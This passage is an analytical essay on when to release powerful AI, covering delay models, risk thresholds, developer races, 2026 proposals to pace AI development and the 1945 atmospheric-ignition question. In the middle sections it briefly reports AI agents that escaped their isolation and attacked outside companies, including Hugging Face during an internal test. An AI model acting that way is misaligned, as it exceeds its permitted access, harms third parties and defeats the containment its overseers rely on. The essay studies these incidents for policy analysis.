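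In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) extends the argument to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because waiting is also dangerous.

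If people have an average of 40 years left to live, roughly 2.5% of them die during each year of waiting. Another year's delay is worthwhile only if safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than 2.5 percentage points. If a year's delay cut the risk from 3% to 1%, the gain would be only two points, so launching at once would be slightly better than waiting the full year. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year justifies no delay if the initial risk is 5%, about eight months if it is 20%, and more than nine years if it is 50%.

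Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once people can study the finished system. For many inputs, the best policy in his model is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. In a scenario where the system already exists and its initial risk is 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper takes an accelerationist position, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. An obvious objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later, whose lives extinction would also prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that a full assessment would need to include factors the paper omits. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the promise of 1,400 years of life. If the launch added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%. A bank's flaw-finding agent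 wouldn't add such years, so its developer can't use this argument to justify releasing it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

So far, delay has helped because safety work made the system less dangerous. It can also help by giving the developer time to find out how dangerous the system is. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the system has a fatal flaw that nobody can repair. Waiting and then releasing it regardless of what the developer learned would be worse than releasing it now, because the risk would be the same and the benefit smaller.

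Suppose that tests during the delay catch two out of three flawed systems and never reject a sound one. If the developer cancels the release whenever the system fails, waiting has an expected value of 0.9215V − 0.01L, which is better than releasing now if L exceeds about 2.4V. The improvement is the option value of the delay, and the developer gets it only by acting on the test results. OpenAI's staff got no such value from a security alert in June 2026, because they let the run continue after tracing the alert to ExploitGym.

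In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply similar reasoning to an economy in which many sectors can switch to a more productive technology while society gradually learns about its risks. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as people become more confident that it is safe. Adopting it everywhere at once would expose every sector to a danger that society might have discovered in a few of them.

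Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, according to the abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. An agent that manages ten times as many payments is more useful to a bank, but its failure could stop ten times as many.

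Testing can lengthen or shorten the best delay before launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 to about 5.1 years after the system becomes available and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the average launch comes earlier, at 4.2 years instead of 6.3, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves the expected outcome by about 3% or more in both scenarios, because the developer can launch early when tests go well and wait when they don't.

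Some writers use option value to argue against regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* argues that governments should often wait to see where problems arise, because early rules may be bad. *Radical Optionality* warns of the same danger but proposes that governments build the capacity now to regulate later. Both arguments depend on which step is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a rule, though usually slowly and after some firms have lost business, but nobody can recall published weights. Option value is therefore a better argument for a restricted release than for a permanent ban, which would also prevent people from learning.

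### When the risk estimate itself may be wrong

An estimate of a very small risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The overall risk is then about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

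A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, with enough scrutiny, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also describe a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The study put the chance of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the study reported.

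Two researchers found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. The physicists who calculated in 1945 that a nuclear test would not ignite the atmosphere also had to consider how far they could trust their reasoning.

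Economic models of AI can contain errors as well. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* added the option of pausing AI development. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. In the corrected results, some pause was best in certain cases.

The correction matters most for very small estimates. Suppose a developer claims a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that its safety argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. The correction has less effect in the delay example, where the estimates are already 3% and 1%. A 10% chance of a flawed argument, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, raises them to 3.7% and 1.9%, so delay is better once L exceeds 1.7V instead of 1.5V.

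Relying on several independent arguments for releasing a system is safer than relying on one. If test results and containment each have a 10% chance of failing to protect people, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But both can fail for the same reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used their hacking skills both to attack an outside company and to escape their isolation.

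### Numerical limits for airliners, reactors and AI

Regulators in some industries set numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and companies between them must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate. In the United States, a reactor's designer must show that a large core meltdown would happen less often than once in 10,000 years, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

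The risks in the delay example far exceed these limits. If the 3% risk fell within a single year and the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be 300 times the level the British regulator considers unacceptable. After the delay, it would still be 100 times that level.

Copying a risk limit from another industry can be misleading, however, because a limit per hour is different from a limit per task. One in a billion per hour is a strict limit for an aircraft. But an AI service with a one-in-a-billion risk per task, handling a million tasks a day, would cause a catastrophe about every 1,000 days on average. Limits also vary greatly between industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

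Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers set risk thresholds and use them to help choose their capability thresholds. Developers would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because they can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. A developer that fixes its limit in advance can't later adjust it to suit a model it wants to release. It may still produce an artificially low risk estimate, so regulators would have to check the calculation.

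A limit should also reflect the size of the benefit, which is hard to measure. Maritime regulators have measured benefit by company revenues in aviation when deciding how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since revenues may not include the value of scientific advances.

Developers have made little progress towards stating risk limits in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which describes help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. Laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition sets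 a severity but no maximum probability.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed method. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, and compares the result with and without AI. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success cause $20 million of expected harm. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, expected harm rises to $60 million, so AI adds $40 million. The method then multiplies this added harm by a factor for the form of release, which is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 for open weights. A factor of 0.1 for selected partners would reduce the added harm to $4 million.

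Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological weapons. They don't calculate expected harm from loss of control, which they treat as one of several dangers that could grow if AI automates AI research. They base their threshold for such research on how much the automation speeds up progress. The risk of competing goals therefore remains the hardest to compare with numerical limits like those for aircraft and reactors.

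### If the probabilities are guesses

No existing test could measure the 3% in the delay example. One response is that a decision-maker has to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster before its 1986 launch without large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that doing nothing is also a choice, and that rough expert estimates are all anyone has to go on. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise suggests using subjective probabilities when experts can't agree.

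The decision may also depend less on the disputed risk estimate than it seems to. Suppose L is ten times V and a delay still reduces V by 5%. If the initial risk is 1%, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by at least 0.45 percentage points. If the initial risk is 10%, the required cut is 0.41 points. Two people whose risk estimates differ tenfold can therefore agree to wait if both believe the delay would cut the risk by half a percentage point.

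This still requires guesswork. To favor the delay, someone who thinks the risk is 1% would have to believe that delaying could roughly halve it, while someone who thinks it is 10% need only expect a small improvement. They may also disagree about L. In Jones's model with γ = 1, it is optimal to use AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1%, but not to use it at all if the risk is 2%. A developer facing this uncertainty should not present its decision as the result of a calculation. It can still publish the range of estimates for which its choice would be right, so that others can see what they would have to believe to agree.

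A related worry is that anyone could block a release by imagining a large enough disaster, however unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this convinces only people who already take those claims seriously. A better safeguard is to ask for a plausible account of how the release would cause the disaster and how delay would prevent it.

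### Who gains and who bears the risk

An expected value adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can favour a release that benefits some people while endangering others. It can also favour releasing for the developer but waiting for society. Suppose the system is worth $100 billion to society, including $10 billion to the developer. A catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, but the developer would bear at most another $10 billion before going bankrupt. Using the original probabilities, society should wait because its loss from a catastrophe (L) is ten times the system's value (V), while the developer does better by releasing now because its L equals its V.

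Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms make inefficient decisions about adopting a technology when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A uniform rule for every sector helps, but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Making developers pay for harm afterwards would work for moderate losses, but would be much less effective against a loss greater than the company's entire value.

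People also have different interests in the timing. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption and may therefore accept a larger gamble than rich people. Bostrom makes a similar argument about old or sick people, who may not live to see a later launch. Both arguments assume these people would share in the benefits. In Jones's first model, everyone gets the same growth and runs the same risk. A poor person who would never receive the extra income or the medical treatment has no reason to accept the danger.

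A limit on individual risk partly protects people from this because it applies no matter how much others might gain. Regulators can also set stricter limits for vulnerable groups, as US rules do for schools, hospitals and prisons near oil and gas facilities. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI. A company that sets its own limit decides how much danger other people must accept from a product it sells.

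## How a rival changes the decision

### The same delay with a competitor

In the delay example, a developer with no competitors should delay its release if L, the damage a catastrophe would do on top of the lost benefit, is more than about 1.5 times the benefit V. Now suppose a rival is building a similar system and has a 50% chance of releasing it during the delay. The rival's system carries the same 3% risk of catastrophe, and its lead would leave the developer only half the benefit.

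- Release now: 0.97V − 0.03L
- Delay, and the rival releases first: 0.485V − 0.03L
- Delay, and the rival does not: 0.9405V − 0.01L
- Delay, on average: 0.71275V − 0.02L

Delay now gives up about 0.257V and avoids only 0.01L, so delay is better when L exceeds about 26V. For a system worth $100 billion, the loss that would justify delay rises from $147.5 billion to almost $2.6 trillion, although the system is no safer.

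The whole increase comes from the half of the benefit that the developer loses to its rival. If the rival's release brought the same benefit as the developer's own, the break-even point would stay at 1.5V, because losing the race would then be no worse than releasing now. The break-even point therefore depends on whose benefit V measures. A bank's customers may not care which company's agent repaired the payment software, but an armed force cares a great deal which side has the agent first.

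| Chance the rival releases first | Benefit left if it does | Delay is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 4.2V |
| 50% | Nine-tenths | 6.3V |
| 50% | Half | 26V |
| 50% | None | 50V |
| 90% | Half | 220V |

These figures apply only if the first release ends the contest. If the rival would release its system anyway, a developer that hurries adds its own risk to the rival's 3%.

### Two developers who reason alike

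The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose L is 10V and both developers choose between releasing now and waiting. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, and the second gets half the benefit. The table gives the expected value for one developer.

| | The rival waits | The rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | 0.61V | 0.19V |
| The developer releases now | 0.67V | 0.43V |

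The developer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and get 0.43V each, although each would get 0.61V if both waited.

If L is above about 13V, waiting is the best response to a rival that waits. An agreement to wait can then hold without penalties, provided each developer can check that the other is keeping it. Below that, a developer gains by breaking the agreement even if it is certain its rival will keep it, so the agreement needs penalties to hold.

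### More teams, and more knowledge of them

Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

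Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. The number of teams matters because a team's carelessness does damage only if that team wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the risk it creates, while the advantage of taking less care stays the same.

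The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If five teams each know only their own capability, each sets its safety level at a fifth of that capability. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from a close race. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by setting its own level just below 0.3. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

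Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Halving it reduces the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams.

The other results have exceptions. If capability matters far more than cutting corners (µ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is lower with five teams (0.5%) than with two (1.3%), because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five is rarely weak. When µ and e are both 0.5, publishing every team's capability lowers the risk with two teams from 78% to 67%.

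The finding about information also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. If a lead only improved a team's odds, teams that discovered a wide gap might compete less. The model also leaves out the choice a developer faces in the delay example, which is whether to wait for safety research.

### Safer technology and earlier use

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can delay using a technology while they learn more about it. They pass through three levels of knowledge at a random pace, and at the third level the technology is completely safe. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. The first state to use the technology successfully wins, and a disaster harms both. Losing is always better than a disaster,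 but how much better depends on the enmity between the states.

In a numerical example with low enmity and one state ahead, safety research can increase the danger. If using the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states wait while one is behind, and use only the weaker version if it catches up. Between 17% and 20%, they use the most powerful version once they are level. Below 17%, they use it at every stage. An improvement that lowers the risk of each use from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because the states stop holding back. Further improvements reduce the danger, since the states are already using the technology as fully as they can.

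Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a technology has become safer, is weaker between bitter enemies. They would use a dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. Before sharing a partial safety technique with its competitors, a laboratory has to consider whether they are holding back a system because of the danger the technique would reduce, since sharing it could lead them to release that system.

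The paper also gives a condition under which both states can wait to use the technology until it is safe. Enmity, multiplied by the chance that the weaker version decides the race in one period, must be no more than twice that version's risk of disaster. If the risk is 1% and the chance is 10%, both states can wait only if they consider losing at most a fifth as bad as a disaster.

A state that is slightly behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level has a fair chance without cheating. This result holds only if enmity is high and the trailing state's technology works reasonably well. Otherwise the trailing state waits, and catching up makes the race riskier.

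All these results describe the least dangerous equilibrium available to the two states, so real states could end up in a more dangerous one. The results also assume that both states would prefer defeat to a shared disaster.

### Five well-meaning developers

A bad release can happen even if no developer is trying to beat the others. Suppose five developers can each release the same system, and releasing it would be a mistake. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the danger. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases the system. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

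The calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently and that one release is enough to do the damage. If all five relied on the same misleading test, they would be wrong together, and the chance would remain 10%. The second assumption fits open weights best, because a developer that offers a model over the internet can withdraw it after others point out the mistake.

One remedy is to let the group decide. If three of the five developers had to agree before anyone could release, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.9%. Giving each developer a veto would lower that chance further, but if each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, at least one would veto it 41% of the time.

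### Reasons to hurry and reasons to doubt them

The case for speed is strongest if the winner's lead would last. In March 2026 the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recorded a debate between two teams of Harvard students. One team argued that technological inferiority was the gravest danger and that an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow, a view close to the Pentagon's policy on speed. The students were assigned their sides, so the debate is useful only for its arguments. In the rival example, the break-even point would rise to 50V if the rival's lead were permanent and left the developer with nothing.

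The rival may also be less careful. If the rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average risk from waiting is 3%, the same as from releasing now. Above 5%, waiting makes a catastrophe more likely and also loses some of the benefit, so it isn't justified at any value of L.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a third argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In a passage that Willison quoted, he says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Such models could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. But he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

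All three arguments depend on what the developer knows about its rival, which may be little. American scientists feared a German atomic bomb that was in fact far from complete. A developer knows its own precautions in detail but hears only rumours about its rival's, so two equally careful developers can each believe the other is reckless. Each would then release a system at 3% risk to prevent a danger the other doesn't pose.

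A lead may also be shorter than the developer expects. Stafford and colleagues point out that criminal groups have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government built. Releasing a model also lets a competitor copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the released model's answers. Suppose that copying leaves the developer only three-quarters of the benefit even when it releases first. The break-even point in the rival example then falls from 26V to about 13V, because the developer gains less by hurrying.

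The second Harvard team argued that the government also needs the rules, supply chains and authority to use what companies build, so speed alone does not produce security. That objection is strongest for an armed force, which gains little from receiving an agent a year early if its officers can't tell when to rely on it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals are meant to reduce the advantage of being first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

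In the rival example, a credible threat to attack a state's system would reduce what the state could gain by rushing to release it. The threat only works if rivals can detect the project in time, agree on which activities would justify an attack, and damage the project enough to matter. A mistake on any of these points could start a war over a system that was never dangerous. The threat also offers little protection against a project that can move to other computers.

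### The calls to slow down in 2026

Other proposals would have developers slow down together. In July 2026 an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to pace AI development. Pachocki signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

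Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. His reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and that the Hugging Face intrusion suggested what a more capable system might do. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

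His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its training and safety practices. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law now makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. The first step matters for the other two because someone has to verify an agreement to wait.

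Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse but do less about competing goals, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson likewise said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described arguments at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models, or even stop training new ones.

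Amodei also wanted to preserve the US lead over China by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft and copying of AI models. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that China might give up the race if it were too far behind to compete, but might take greater risks if it were hostile and only slightly behind.

President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge. The essay also reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg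 Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can delay one model on its own, but it has more to lose if its competitors don't delay theirs.

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. He argued that developers' choices change the chance of an AI disaster, so it should not be treated as fixed. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic stated in the registration document for its share sale that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can sue over a misleading registration document, so it is better evidence than an essay of what the company has promised. However, the company's spokesperson told Mills that it might slow down even at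 a cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

### A common limit based on prediction

An agreement to slow down needs something that everyone can measure. On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its perplexity is lower when it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that follow. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. A natural logarithm of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50% for the correct token.

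OpenAI's perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki wrote that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expected further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their chains of thought.

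One serious weakness of perplexity per token as a measure is that scores from different companies are hard to compare. David Manheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A single limit would therefore stop Anthropic earlier. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring by bytes of text instead. Companies would also need a shared set of test passages.

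The perplexity score also doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. But Pachocki says the limits should use other measurements too.

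By the end of November, Microsoft had published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. The score was directly comparable with OpenAI's because both used the same tokens and test text. Anthropic had published none. It had recently sold shares to the public, and securities rules restricted what it could say until December 14. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date, and that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

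Until the companies agree on a limit, publishing scores could make the race more dangerous. Pachocki accepts that it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge usually increases the danger, because a company that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. If the companies do agree on a limit, the same scores would make it enforceable.

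### What governments have agreed

The accord that six companies signed with the White House on September 29 does little to slow the race. It is voluntary and covers only internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but those rules may still allow it to build the next model as fast as it can. Altman has suggested using perplexity to help develop the safety standards that the accord promises.

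A limit that binds only American companies does not address the argument about China. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries falls within certain ranges. It would also require the United States to share technology with China, while Amodei's plan would restrict what China can obtain.

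The two governments announced something much more modest in September. They agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel can help prevent one country from mistaking an agent's unauthorised attack for an act of war, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other is holding back a more capable system.

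## Nuclear weapons: the 1945 test and human control of launch

In 1942, American physicists believed they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. The United States exploded the first one in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, in a test called Trinity, although a few of its designers had once feared that such a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Governments with nuclear weapons have since also had to decide who or what may launch them, and they are still revising those decisions.

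### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The Manhattan Project, the secret US programme to build an atomic bomb, formally began in August 1942, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). That summer Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists in Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski.

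The group was already discussing whether an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, when Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other nuclei and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen react too, the explosion would spread through the whole atmosphere.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened next. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other electrically, could get close enough to react. He found a reaction "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had Konopinski study the question in more detail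 at Los Alamos.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, the Los Alamos report LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot nitrogen nuclei pass energy to electrons, which lose it by emitting radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the gains and losses at a range of temperatures. Where they lacked a measurement, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react at such energies, so in one version of the calculation they assumed that the nuclei would react every time they touched.

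The safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, has to stay above 1 for the fire to die out. The calculated factor always did, but it fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. A block of uranium that size would weigh about 19,000 tonnes, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, an effect that Compton had discovered in the 1920s.

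Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious than Bethe. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. They also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

### Who checked the calculation

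The work was secret, so only people inside the project could check it before the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates LA-602 to 1946, the year after the test, so the people who approved the test had to rely on earlier calculations. Teller, who had raised the worry, co-wrote LA-602 in answer to it.

Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first nuclear reactor, also worked on the problem. He thought ignition unlikely but worried that such extreme heat might produce some undiscovered effect, according to Salisbury CND (2025), a British campaign group that cites Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Compton, one of the project's most senior scientists, had to rely on what his colleagues told him. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so the idea of ignition still troubled him after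 the war.

On the day of the test, Bethe's only worry was that the bomb might fail to explode, because he had helped to design the part that started the chain reaction. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite and, if it did, whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, recalled being annoyed by this in an oral history that Slashdot excerpted. Bethe thought Fermi was only trying to relieve the tension.

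James Conant, president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, was less sure. *James B. Conant's Eyewitness Account*, published by the National Security Archive, describes a sky full of white light "like the end of the world". For a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The "three in a million" limit

In the usual version of the story, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the planet had been more than three in a million. If the story is true, he was one of the first officials to set a numerical limit on the risk of human extinction.

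The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959, 14 years after the test. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the limit in her article as three in a million. Horgan gives the odds in the same article as slightly less than one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of about nine, probably because somebody reversed the numbers in retelling the story.

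Compton's and Bethe's own accounts are better reasons to doubt the limit than this discrepancy. Compton had already described the episode in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, without giving a probability. He wrote that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. He thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all of igniting the atmosphere.

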